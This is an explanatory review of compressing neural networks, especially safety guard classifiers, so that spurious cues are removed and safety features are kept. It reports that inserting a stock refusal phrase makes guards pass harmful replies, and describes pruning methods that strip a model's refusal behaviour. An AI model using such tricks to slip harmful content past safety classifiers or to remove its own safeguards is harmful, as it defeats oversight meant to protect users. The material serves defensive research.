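# Removing spurious features from compressed neural networks without losing safety-relevant ones

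## What selective removal means

Compression makes a trained neural network smaller, so that it fits on a phone or costs less to run. Most compression methods discard part of what the network learned in training. Selective removal means trying to compress the network in a way that discards a misleading feature but keeps the features its safe behaviour depends on.

Both spurious and safety-relevant features matter in safety guards, which are classifiers that read a conversation with a chatbot and label a request or reply as harmful or harmless. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) describe how Meta built a 440-megabyte guard that runs on an Android phone. The ordinary small guard in the same family takes up 2.8 gigabytes. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that many guards, including the Llama Guard 3 models, label some harmful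 replies as harmless once someone inserts a stock refusal such as "I cannot fulfill your request".

An engineer who has to delete much of a guard model would want to remove its reliance on refusal phrases while keeping its ability to detect harmful content. Neither study tried this. Fedorov and colleagues compressed a guard model and measured its overall accuracy, but did not test whether it relied on refusal phrases. Feng and colleagues reduced that reliance in guard models, but were not trying to make them smaller.

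### How a network holds a feature

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function to get a new list. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the numbers in the lists, called activations, depend on the input. A neuron is one position in such a list. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations and can use to produce its output, such as the presence of a refusal phrase or instructions for a crime.

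Removal would be easy if each feature had its own neuron, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that this seems to be rare in large language models. The paper treats a feature as a direction, a fixed pattern across a layer's neurons that appears in the activations in proportion to how strongly the feature is present. Directions can overlap, so a layer can hold more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

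Features can share neurons with little error as long as they rarely occur together. In a layer with two neurons and three features, a refusal phrase could have the direction (1, 0), harmful instructions (−0.5, 0.87) and medical vocabulary (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds the two products and sets any negative sum to zero. A reply with harmful instructions alone gives a reading of 1 for harmful instructions and 0 for the other two features. A reply with both a refusal phrase and harmful instructions has the activations (0.5, 0.87), which give a reading of only 0.5 for each of those two features.

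Deleting the first neuron removes the refusal phrase completely, which may have been the aim. But the reading for harmful instructions on their own is now 0.75, because the deleted neuron carried part of their direction. This is a minimal example of entanglement, which takes more elaborate methods to measure in real networks.

Elhage and colleagues found the same tradeoff in small networks trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks stored more than two, so their directions overlapped. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

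### Pruning, quantization and distillation

The three most common ways to shrink a language model for small devices are quantization, pruning and distillation, according to *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026).

Pruning removes parts of a network. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, which leaves the weight matrix the same shape. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or layers, which makes the matrices smaller. Fedorov and colleagues did both kinds of structured pruning. They cut their model from 16 layers to 12 by removing layers whose output points in nearly the same direction as their input, since such layers change little. Inside the remaining layers, they cut the widest set of neurons from 8,192 to 6,400, keeping those with the highest average squared activation on the training data. They also trimmed the final layer from about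 128,000 possible output tokens to the 20 needed for a guard model's verdicts, a rare case where a deletion does not hurt performance on the task.

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. In the scheme that Fedorov and colleagues used, 256 weights share one scale, equal to the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 7.5, and each weight becomes a whole-number multiple of that scale, from −8 to 7 times. If the largest absolute weight is 0.75, the scale is 0.1, so a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.04 becomes zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes pruning as multiplying the weights by a mask of zeros and ones, and quantization as adding a small bounded error to each weight.

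Distillation trains a small student network to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher. Engineers often use it to recover performance lost in pruning, as *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) does for a Polish language model. The phone-sized guard was distilled from an 8-billion-parameter guard, which added 1.3 points of F1 (a score that balances missed detections against false alarms) over ordinary fine-tuning. Because the student is trained to match the teacher's outputs, it is also likely to learn any shortcut that shaped them.

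### Three scores for ranking weights

Unstructured pruning needs a rule for deciding which weights to delete. Write Wᵢⱼ for the weight that connects input j to output i.

The oldest of the three relevant rules is magnitude, |Wᵢⱼ|, which keeps large weights and deletes small ones without using any data.

Wanda, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, multiplies the magnitude by the size of what arrives at the weight:

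|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

Here ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the summed squares of the activations at input j over a set of calibration data. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 0.2 and 0.5, and the inputs have norms of 10 and 1. Magnitude pruning deletes the first weight because it is smaller. Wanda scores the weights at 2 and 0.5 and deletes the second, which disturbs the neuron's output less. Wanda compares weights only with others that feed the same output, so every output loses the same share. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with half the weights removed, Sun and colleagues measured an average accuracy over seven tasks of 54.2% with Wanda and 46.9% with magnitude pruning, compared with 60.0% for the intact model.

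The calibration data were 128 passages of web text. This choice matters for safety because Wanda keeps weights that receive large inputs on the calibration text and deletes those that receive small ones. A weight used only for handling harmful requests may well receive small inputs on ordinary web pages and be deleted.

SNIP replaces the size of the input with the effect on the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

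|Wᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ|

*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) introduced a way to prune a network before training by scoring each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its loss gradient. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied this score to trained language models, using a loss that is low when the model finds a chosen reference response likely. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero, but not whether it would rise or fall. For example, deleting a weight of 0.5 would raise the loss by about 0.2 if its gradient is −0.4, and lower it by about 0.2 if its gradient is +0.4. SNIP scores the weight at 0.2 in both cases and keeps it, because it deletes only weights that hardly affect the loss in either direction.

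Plain SNIP ignores the sign of a weight's effect, so it can protect a weight that makes the responses worse. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, therefore keep the sign when they score the behaviour they want to remove, and prune only weights that support it. Both versions of the score depend on the reference responses. Using recipes instead of refusals as references changes how the weights are ranked, so the score can be used to target one behaviour.

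### Spurious for one label, useful for another

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed the machine-learning literature in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* and found that this definition is seldom used by researchers, who instead judge a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a human would use it, or whether it does social harm. In one of their examples, a classifier meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in slightly different positions at different hospitals.

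For such cases, a spurious feature can be defined as one that predicts a given label in the training data but does not determine it, so that relying on it fails when the correlation breaks. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the label. The metal token is spurious for pneumonia but would be good evidence of which hospital took the picture. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) formally defines spuriousness for a pair of label and attribute. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) adds that the same spurious feature can harm one model but not another.

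Safety relevance is relative too, this time to a stated behaviour. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, studied models that take images and text and that developers had fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. In one of the fine-tuning datasets, "what" opened over 80% of the safe questions, and "share" opened only unsafe ones. For the behaviour "refuse harmful requests", the opening word is spurious, and a content word such as "crime" belongs to what they call the core features. (They pruned nothing; their study covers a spurious feature and a safe behaviour.)

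Some guards give two verdicts on a reply, one on whether it refuses the request and one on whether it is harmful. A refusal phrase is valid evidence for the first verdict, and a guard must be able to recognise it. But the phrase doesn't show whether the reply is harmful, because a reply can open with an apology and then supply the instructions anyway. The training data obscure this. Feng and colleagues counted 10,651 refusals among the replies to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset for training guards, and all of them were labelled "unharmful". Selective removal should therefore keep the refusal feature but remove its influence on the harm verdict.

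### Two conditions, each with a threshold

To say whether a removal was selective, one first needs a measure of a feature's effect. A simple one uses pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature and records how far the output differs between the two, on average. Call the effect of the target feature T and the effect of the feature to be retained R. A removal is selective, at thresholds α and ε, if

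T(after) ≤ (1 − α) · T(before), and

|R(after) − R(before)| ≤ ε.

Suppose that before an edit, inserting a refusal phrase flips the verdict on 20 of 100 harmful replies, and replacing harmless content with harmful content raises the share of "harmful" verdicts by 80 percentage points. With α at 0.75 and ε at 2 points, the edit passes if the phrase flips at most 5 verdicts afterward and the increase stays between 78 and 82 points.

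Neither condition is enough alone. Leaving the guard unchanged satisfies the condition on R. The condition on T is almost as easy to satisfy, since a guard that flags nothing would show no flips, because only replies flagged before the insertion can flip afterwards.

Wei and colleagues applied the same two requirements, but with safety behavior as the target for removal. To see how fragile safety training is, they looked for weights whose removal strongly affects a set of refusals but has little effect on general language tasks. They selected the weights that scored highest on the refusals and excluded those that also scored high on the general tasks. (They call single weights "neurons", which can be confusing.) Nothing in this method is specific to safety, so one could in principle use it to target a shortcut instead.

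Whether removal counts as selective depends on the thresholds and on how hard one prunes. To account for the amount of pruning, Orgad and colleagues prune at many sparsity levels and plot the behaviour removed against the ability lost. If the two are separable, the unwanted behaviour falls steeply before general ability declines, whereas if they are entangled, ability falls in proportion to the behaviour.

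Selective pruning in this sense need not make a model much smaller. Orgad and colleagues deleted between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the parameters, or at most 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model, which saves almost no memory. Whether pruning can stay this precise when an engineer also has to delete half the network is a separate question.

### What "removed" can mean

People use the word "removed" for three different outcomes, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

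The weakest meaning of removal is that the output no longer uses the feature. One can test this by inserting the refusal phrase and checking whether the verdict changes. In the two-neuron example, the layer that produces the harm verdict could stop using the refusal direction. The activations would not change, so a probe (a separate predictor trained to read a feature from activations) would still detect the phrase. This is the right outcome for the guard, because the refusal verdict still depends on the phrase. Feng and colleagues report something close to this. Their guards recognised real refusals about as well after the shortcut was suppressed as before.

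A stronger claim is that nobody can read the feature from the activations any more, which is the aim of concept erasure. The evidence for this is a probe that predicts the feature no better than chance. That result applies only to probes of the same kind, since a nonlinear probe may detect a feature that a linear probe misses.

The last is that nobody can restore the feature's effect with few examples and little training. Testing this means trying to restore it, with a stated limit on examples and training steps. Orgad and colleagues tried to restore the ability to write harmful responses, which is a capability and not a spurious feature, but the result applies to pruning more widely. The pruned models complied far less with harmful requests, yet they could still recognise such requests and explain the risks, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely brought the compliance back. A shortcut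 may return even if nobody tries to restore it, because a developer who later updates the pruned guard on WildGuardMix trains it again on the same 10,651 refusals, all labelled unharmful.

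## What ordinary compression does to both kinds of feature

Engineers usually compress a network without targeting particular features. They choose a size, and the method deletes the lowest-scoring weights or rounds all of them. If this tended to discard spurious features first, selective removal would be unnecessary. Compression would be a safety risk, even when overall accuracy did not fall, if it tended to discard safety-relevant features first. Researchers have looked for both effects, mostly in separate experiments.

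### Why frequent features should survive

Wanda scores a weight by its magnitude times the norm of its input over the calibration data. Elluru and colleagues work out what this protects. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx and pruning deletes some of its weights. If one ignores correlations between inputs, the expected squared change in the layer's output is the sum, over the deleted weights, of

Wᵢⱼ² · E[xⱼ²]

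where E[xⱼ²] is the average squared value of input j. Wanda's score is the square root of this term, up to a constant. Deleting the lowest-scoring weights therefore disturbs the layer's output about as little as possible on the calibration data.

A feature's frequency affects a weight's score through the average. Suppose input 1 carries a feature present in a quarter of the calibration tokens, and input 2 carries a feature present in one token out of 2,500. Each input is 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise. The averages are 0.25 and 0.0004, and their square roots are 0.5 and 0.02. A weight on input 2 must be 25 times as large as a weight on input 1 to get the same score.

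Shortcuts tend to be frequent, because a network is unlikely to learn a cue that rarely accompanies a label. Wanda, when calibrated on web text, is therefore likely to keep many shortcuts and lose some safety-relevant features that rarely occur in that text.

This conclusion is deduced from the formula, not shown by experiment, and it may not always hold. In a network with superposition, an input carries parts of many features, so a rare feature that shares neurons with common ones is partly protected. The choice of calibration data also matters. Fedorov and colleagues chose which neurons to keep in their phone-sized guard by measuring activations on the guard's own training data, where harmful content is common. The formula also describes only one layer at a time, and Elluru and colleagues point out that keeping each layer's output roughly intact does not guarantee that the whole computation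 survives.

Magnitude pruning uses no calibration data, but how often a group appears in the training data can still matter if pruning happens during training. Training minimises the average loss over the training examples. If a group makes up less than 1% of the examples, a network with few weights left can get that group wrong with little increase in the average loss.

### Errors in rare groups

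The early evidence came from image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) applied magnitude pruning to networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks at each sparsity level because networks trained from different random starting points disagree somewhat even without pruning. For each class, they subtracted a network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class and tested whether the result differed between unpruned and pruned networks.

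At 50% sparsity, overall accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but 170 classes shifted significantly. At 90%, accuracy was 72.6% and 637 classes shifted. About 50 classes would pass the significance test by chance at the threshold used, so the 68 classes that shifted at 30% sparsity are weak evidence. Some classes gained from pruning, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain.

Hooker and colleagues also identified individual images for which the networks' most common prediction changed after pruning, and had 85 people examine a sample of 1,230 changed and unchanged images. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the changed images, compared with 9% of the others, and 59% of the changed images showed several objects, compared with 40%. Pruning therefore removed some of the networks' ability to reproduce doubtful labels, which may not matter much. The pruned networks'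 greater sensitivity to damaged images is harder to dismiss. At 90% sparsity, their accuracy on images with one kind of grainy noise was 40% lower, in relative terms, than the intact networks' accuracy on the same images.

An ImageNet class is not a spurious feature. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, came closer with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, by training classifiers to recognise blond hair. Blond women make up 14% of the training photographs and blond men only 0.85%, so being male is a tempting shortcut to the answer "not blond". Pruning to 95% sparsity lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the errors changed by very different proportions:

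| Error | Intact | 95% pruned (approx.) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men labelled blond | 0.9% | 1.4% | +50% |
| Non-blond women labelled blond | 4.1% | 4.4% | +6% |
| Blond men labelled not blond | 62.7% | 67.9% | +8% |
| Blond women labelled not blond | 19.1% | 26.8% | +40% |

Hooker and colleagues stress the contrast between the first two rows, connect it to the scarcity of blond men, and conclude that compression sacrifices rare attributes to preserve overall performance. But the 50% increase starts from a very low rate and comes to about half a percentage point. A network that relied more heavily on the shortcut "men are not blond" would label fewer men blond, but these networks labelled more non-blond men blond. They also missed more blond men, as one would expect from a stronger shortcut, but the increase was larger for blond women. The simplest explanation is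 that the pruned networks became worse at judging hair colour.

The results for age are better evidence that pruning hurts rare groups. The error rate rose by 21% for young people and by 36% for older people, who appear in fewer of the photographs. Measured in percentage points, the increase for older people was about twice as large.

Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, found that much of this damage is avoidable. They trained networks to predict all 40 of CelebA's attributes and measured bias amplification. For example, if women are 70% of the people with wavy hair in the test photographs but 75% of the people the network labels as having wavy hair, the bias amplification is 0.05. Bias amplification comes closer to measuring a shortcut than an error rate does, because it compares the correlation in the network's output with the one in the data.

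At 90% to 95% sparsity, none of the measures of bias increased significantly. Between 95% and 99.5%, bias amplification increased for some attributes. Measuring accuracy alone would not have detected this change, since accuracy was 90.4% for the intact networks, 91.3% at 95% sparsity and 91.5% at 99%.

Several choices may explain why these networks did better than the earlier ones. Iofinova and colleagues trained for longer and ranked all the weights in the network together, whereas Hooker and colleagues removed the same share from every layer. Training on 40 attributes at once also helped, even without pruning. For the label "oval face", bias amplification with respect to gender was 0.15 in an unpruned network trained on that attribute alone and 0.04 in one trained on all 40.

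They connect the increase at extreme sparsity to two other changes. More of the predicted probabilities fell between 0.1 and 0.9, where the network is unsure, and the predictions for different attributes became more correlated. They measured this correlation by testing how well a linear regression could predict the network's output for one attribute from its outputs for the others. They suggest that a high correlation indicates a less expressive final layer, which forces the attributes to share more of the same representation. That would be entanglement caused by pruning, but they note that correlated outputs do not show that the network uses one attribute to predict another.

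These three studies tested compression together with correlations in the data. None of them involved a safety-relevant feature.

### Dropping image tokens instead of weights

A more recent study covers eight datasets, but it prunes tokens rather than weights, in a model called CLIP. CLIP represents images and captions as vectors in the same space, so it can classify a photograph by finding the closest caption. The version studied divides each image into 256 patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. Token pruning drops some of each image's tokens, which makes the model faster but no smaller, because all the weights remain.

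In *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, Zawish and Davy (2026) dropped half of the tokens and measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among all combinations of label and spurious attribute. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so waterbirds on land are one of the hard groups.

Averaged across datasets, five standard methods, which choose tokens by attention or redundancy, changed worst-group accuracy by −7.1% to +2.3% relative to the intact model. All five raised it on Waterbirds, from 50.8% to between 56.7% and 62.7%, but lowered it on CelebA, from 79.6% to between 71.2% and 78.8%. The location of the misleading cue probably explains some of this difference. In Waterbirds the cue is the background, which token pruning can partly drop, while in CelebA it is gender, which is visible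 in the face itself.

A sixth method keeps the tokens that most resemble a caption such as "a photo of a bird", and it lowered worst-group accuracy by 36.7% on average. Zawish and Davy explain this failure as "spurious inversion". CLIP learned from captioned web images, where birds vary greatly in shape and pose but the water around them looks much the same. CLIP may therefore match the caption to water more consistently than to the bird. If so, the method keeps tokens that show water instead of the bird.

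The largest changes came from Zawish and Davy's own method, which does aim at the background. It sorts the patches of an image into clusters, takes one cluster to be the object, blacks out everything else, and runs the image through CLIP again with half the tokens. They report that this raised worst-group accuracy by a relative 82.5% on UrbanCars, a dataset of cars in city and country scenes, and lowered it by a relative 70.0% on ImageNet-9. (The UrbanCars accuracies in the table below are averages over three runs and give a rise of about 77%.) FastV is one of the five standard methods, and SIM is explained after the table.

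| Dataset | SIM | Intact | FastV | Mask and prune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +0.044 | 50.8% | 59.3% | 67.3% |
| UrbanCars | +0.051 | 22.8% | 26.2% | 40.3% |
| MetaShifts | +0.025 | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% |
| CelebA | −0.019 | 79.6% | 75.6% | 64.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.021 | 87.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| OxfordPets | −0.024 | 52.6% | 52.6% | 0.0% |
| Caltech101 | −0.019 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
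| ImageNet-D | −0.016 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On UrbanCars, most of the gain came from masking. Masking without dropping tokens reached 39.3%, while dropping half the tokens without masking reached 29.0%.

Zawish and Davy propose a way to tell in advance whether masking will help. Their Spurious Inversion Metric (SIM) compares how closely the background patches and the object patches resemble the caption:

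SIM = average over groups of (background similarity − object similarity)

A positive value means the background matches the caption better than the object does, so masking should help. A negative value means masking should hurt. The sign was right on seven of the eight datasets. If each prediction were a coin toss, the chance of getting at least seven right would be 9 in 256, or 0.035. The seven include ImageNet-D, which was counted as a correct prediction of harm even though worst-group accuracy was zero both before and after masking. Without it, six of seven predictions were right, and the chance of doing at least that well is 8 in 128, or 0.063, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

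How they choose the object is a more serious problem. According to their description, on datasets where they expect the background to be spurious, they take the cluster that *least* resembles the caption to be the object. On datasets such as CelebA, where they expect the spurious cue to be part of the object, they do the reverse. This rule largely determines the sign of SIM before it is measured. In all six versions of CLIP they tried, SIM is indeed positive on exactly the three datasets they describe as having a stable link between background and class, and negative on the other five. The seven correct predictions may therefore show that the two researchers could guess where masking would help, and reveal little about CLIP.

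The metric also did not improve on ordinary pruning. Masking when SIM is positive and using FastV otherwise gave an average worst-group accuracy of 49.4%, compared with 51.1% for always using FastV. The difference comes from MetaShifts, the only dataset where SIM had the wrong sign. The spurious attribute in MetaShifts is spread over 11 kinds of scene.

These results relate to weight pruning only by analogy, because dropping a token removes part of one image, while deleting a weight changes how the network handles every image. Zawish and Davy tested compression and spurious features, but again did not include a safety-relevant feature.

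### Rotated and replaced features

Elluru and colleagues compared the activations of intact and compressed models to see what compression does to the features themselves. They used BLIP-VQA and LLaVA-1.5, two models that answer questions about images, and compressed only the parts that process the image and pass it on to the language model. In one version they used Wanda to remove half the weights, and in the other they stored the weights as 4-bit integers (INT4).

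Their tool was a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite activations as a few active units, called latents, from a large dictionary. Each latent has a direction in activation space and ideally corresponds to one feature. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models at once and gives each latent two directions, one for the intact model and one for the compressed one.

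Comparing a feature's directions in the intact and compressed models shows what compression did to it. If the direction has almost no length in the compressed model, the feature exists only in the intact one. If the direction has almost no length in the intact model, compression created the feature. If both directions have a similar length, the models share the feature, and the cosine of the angle between the directions shows how far it has turned. Elluru and colleagues count a shared feature as aligned when the cosine is at least 0.8 and as redirected when it is below 0.5.

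After Wanda pruning, BLIP-VQA shared 98% of its features with the intact model, but their average cosine was 0.10, meaning they had rotated to nearly a right angle from the originals. After INT4 quantization, it shared 64%, with an average cosine of 0.69. The contrast was weaker in LLaVA, which shared 92% of its features with an average cosine of 0.47 after Wanda, and 76% with an average cosine of 0.73 after INT4. In both models, quantization replaced more features than pruning did but rotated the shared ones less.

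Rotating a feature weakens the reading that later layers get from it. If the feature keeps its length but the cosine between its old and new directions is 0.47, a later layer that still uses the old direction gets a reading of 0.47 instead of 1. The rest of the feature now lies along other directions, where it can interfere with the readings of other features.

Elluru and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of error each method introduces. Wanda keeps the most heavily used connections, so the same features tend to remain. But it changes each deleted weight by its full value, and the combined effect can rotate or weaken the pattern that represents a feature. With quantization, the surviving features keep their directions as long as the rounding errors change the layer's output only slightly, but these small errors can still reorder connections that hardly mattered before.

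A second analysis fits this account. It ranked each model's components by how much restoring each one's original activations helped the model recover the right answer. The overlap for the 25 most important components was similar after both methods, at 0.72 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 25 least important, it was 0.56 and 0.44 after Wanda but only 0.16 and 0.12 after INT4.

Keeping a feature in rotated form gave no advantage in accuracy. On TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, LLaVA scored 47.9% intact, 45.6% with INT4 and 42.0% with Wanda. The feature percentages may rest on a minority of the dictionary, because 61% to 75% of the latents in the smaller crosscoders trained on the pruned models never became active. The images in this comparison came with questions about colour and size, so the comparison shows what happens to ordinary visual features, not safety-relevant ones.

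### Lost refusals and broken output

To test safety, Elluru and colleagues used a larger model, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6. They wrote 420 harmful inputs and paired each with a harmless counterpart. The harmful content was in the text, the image, or text written inside the image. Another language model judged whether each answer to a harmful input was a refusal and whether it was coherent.

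The second judgment is needed because a badly damaged model can produce text that looks like a refusal but makes no sense. Elluru and colleagues therefore sorted the answers into coherent compliance, incoherent output and genuine refusals:

| Compression | Compliance | Incoherent | Genuine refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| Wanda, 10% sparsity | 61.6% | 1.4% | 37.0% |
| Wanda, 20% | 62.3% | 2.1% | 35.6% |
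| Wanda, 30% | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.7% |
| Wanda, 50% | 56.1% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| 4-bit quantization (NF4) | 64.2% | 1.9% | 33.9% |

At 50% sparsity, the model gave far fewer genuine refusals, and compliance fell only because more than a fifth of its answers had become nonsense. Counting only compliance would therefore make the model look safest at that level.

The table also lets us roughly separate general damage from damage to refusal. The intact model refused in 39% of its coherent answers, compared with 33% at 30% sparsity and 28% at 50%. General breakdown therefore explains only part of the loss at 50%. The evidence is weaker at low sparsity, where the drop from 39.0% to 37.0% amounts to about eight answers.

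The study doesn't establish that rotated features caused the lost refusals, because the crosscoder comparison used smaller models, different questions and a different 4-bit format.

Elluru and colleagues also tested whether refusal depends on a few components. They pruned only the 30 components that contributed most to refusal, to 50% sparsity. The model still gave genuine refusals to 32.5% of the harmful inputs, almost the same as when they pruned 30 random components (32.6%). Pruning the 51 remaining components lowered the figure to 27.7% and made 12.6% of the answers incoherent. At the level of whole components, refusal in this model is spread out, and it seems to decline as damage accumulates. This is compatible with the work of Wei and colleagues and of Orgad and colleagues, who selected single weights for their effect on a chosen behaviour.

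### Removing whole layers and retraining

*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to measuring both kinds of feature in a compressed model. The researchers removed whole layers from four chatbots with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They chose the layers that changed their input least, as Fedorov and colleagues did when shortening their guard. Two of the models lost 2 of 16 layers, SmolLM2 lost 4 of 24, and Qwen2.5 lost 7 of 28.

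Dhoka and colleagues gave each model 100 unsafe prompts and 100 harmless ones from XSTest, a test designed to reveal exaggerated caution. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. For instance, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". Over-refusal is therefore a sign that a model relies on a spurious feature, and refusal of unsafe prompts is the safe behaviour to preserve. Both are measures of behaviour, and the researchers did not look for the features inside the models.

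The four models refused between 66% and 97% of the unsafe prompts before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards. Refusals fell even though 21 of the 126 examples used to score the layers came from a pool of safety data. Adding safety data to the calibration set was therefore not enough to protect refusal here, although scores for whole layers are too coarse to protect a particular feature anyway.

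Mathematical reasoning and function calling (producing correctly formatted calls to other software) kept at most 7% of their original scores in every model. Safety was, on average, the second least damaged of six abilities, even after Dhoka and colleagues corrected their balanced safety score, which gives half marks to a model that never refuses. So the loss of refusals need not mean that safety is especially fragile. Some of the loss may be general breakdown, because the researchers counted an answer as a refusal if its opening contained one of 27 stock phrases, and did not separate incoherent answers from compliant ones.

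Pruning reduced both Qwen's over-refusal and its refusal of unsafe prompts. The intact model refused 97% of the unsafe prompts and 51% of the harmless ones. Its balanced score, which is the average of the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the compliance rate on harmless ones, was 0.73. Pruning reduced this score to about 0.58. Since the pruned model refused between 29% and 51% of the unsafe prompts, the lower score implies that it refused roughly 12% to 34% of the harmless ones.

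Dhoka and colleagues then retrained the pruned models to recover lost abilities, using answers that the intact models had written. The result for Qwen depended heavily on the mixture of data:

- Equal amounts of data for all six types of training example, including safety, brought back the intact model's habits. Qwen refused 59% of the harmless prompts after a million tokens of training, and 52% after 4.48 million.
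- A planning algorithm that tried to maximise overall recovery gave no tokens to safety data. Qwen then refused only 6% of the harmless prompts, but also only 50% of the unsafe ones.
- Giving more data to the abilities that pruning had damaged most led to refusals of 9% of the harmless prompts. The balanced score implies that Qwen still refused about 68% of the unsafe ones.

The balanced score after the planned retraining was 0.72, almost the same as the intact model's 0.73, although the retrained model refused about half as many unsafe prompts. A single score can therefore stay nearly the same while both kinds of refusal change substantially. SmolLM2 showed a similar tradeoff. With one version of the planned mixture, it refused 8% of harmless prompts and 43% of unsafe ones, compared with 21% and 75% after equal mixing.

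Dhoka and colleagues observe that when retraining reduced over-refusal, it often reduced proper refusal too. But the third result for Qwen suggests that the two do not have to fall together, because it had many more proper refusals than the planned mixture and only slightly more over-refusal.

### No consistent preference

The evidence does not show that untargeted compression consistently favours either spurious or safety-relevant features. The same token pruning helped with a spurious background in Waterbirds but made results worse on CelebA. Moderate pruning barely changed bias in the networks that Iofinova and colleagues studied. Removing layers from Qwen weakened both over-refusal and appropriate refusals.

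This is expected, because magnitude, Wanda and the layer score do not measure whether a feature causes the label or merely accompanies it, or whether a safe behaviour depends on it. Frequency may give shortcuts an advantage in some models, but confirming this would require varying the calibration data and measuring both kinds of feature.

The evidence for a difference between methods is stronger. Storing 32-bit weights in 8 bits saves about as much memory as removing three quarters of them. In 2019 experiments by Hooker and colleagues, 8-bit storage significantly shifted 119 to 144 ImageNet classes, while removing 70% of the weights shifted 372. In LLaVA, 4-bit quantization preserved more genuine refusals than pruning half of the weights. An engineer who mainly wants to keep a safety-relevant feature therefore has some reason to prefer quantization. But a method that disturbs a network less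 is also likely to leave its shortcuts in place, so a guard that relies on refusal phrases before quantization will probably rely on them afterward.

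## How co-occurrence and entanglement are measured

Ordinary compression does not consistently remove spurious features over safety-relevant ones, or the reverse, so an engineer who wants to delete only the spurious ones has to know how the two are connected. Co-occurrence is how often two features appear in the same inputs in the data, compared with how often they would if they were independent. Two features are entangled when they share directions, neurons or weights in the network, so that changing one changes the other.

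Researchers measure co-occurrence and entanglement at five levels: the labels in the training data, the activations, the geometry of the representation, the weights, and the effect of removing a feature. Two features can look closely connected at one level and unconnected at another.

### Labels in the training data

The simplest measurement doesn't need a network. One notes for every example whether each feature is present and counts the four combinations. Feng and colleagues did this for the replies to harmful prompts in two datasets for training guards, WildGuardMix and GR-Train:

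| Reply | Label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Refusal | Unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Not a refusal | Harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Not a refusal | Unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Total | | 21,286 | 43,074 |

If refusal and harm were independent, WildGuardMix would contain about 4,174 harmful refusals and GR-Train about 9,448. Both contain fewer, probably because developers often collect harmless replies from chatbots trained to refuse and harmful replies from models without that training. Neither source is likely to produce many replies that apologise and then give harmful instructions.

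The conditional probability P(harmful | refusal) is the share of refusals that are labelled harmful. It is 0% in WildGuardMix and 0.6% in GR-Train. Among replies that are not refusals, 78% are labelled harmful in WildGuardMix and 88% in GR-Train. Conditional probability depends on the order of the two features. In WildGuardMix, every refusal is labelled unharmful, but only 82% of unharmful replies are refusals.

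The phi coefficient summarises all four counts in one number. Let a be the number of examples with both features, b and c the numbers with only the first or only the second, and d the number with neither. Then

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Phi is 0 if the features are independent, 1 if they are always present or absent together, and −1 if every example has exactly one of them. For refusal and harm in WildGuardMix, this gives

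φ = (0 · 2,294 − 10,651 · 8,341) / √(10,651 · 10,635 · 8,341 · 12,945) = −0.80

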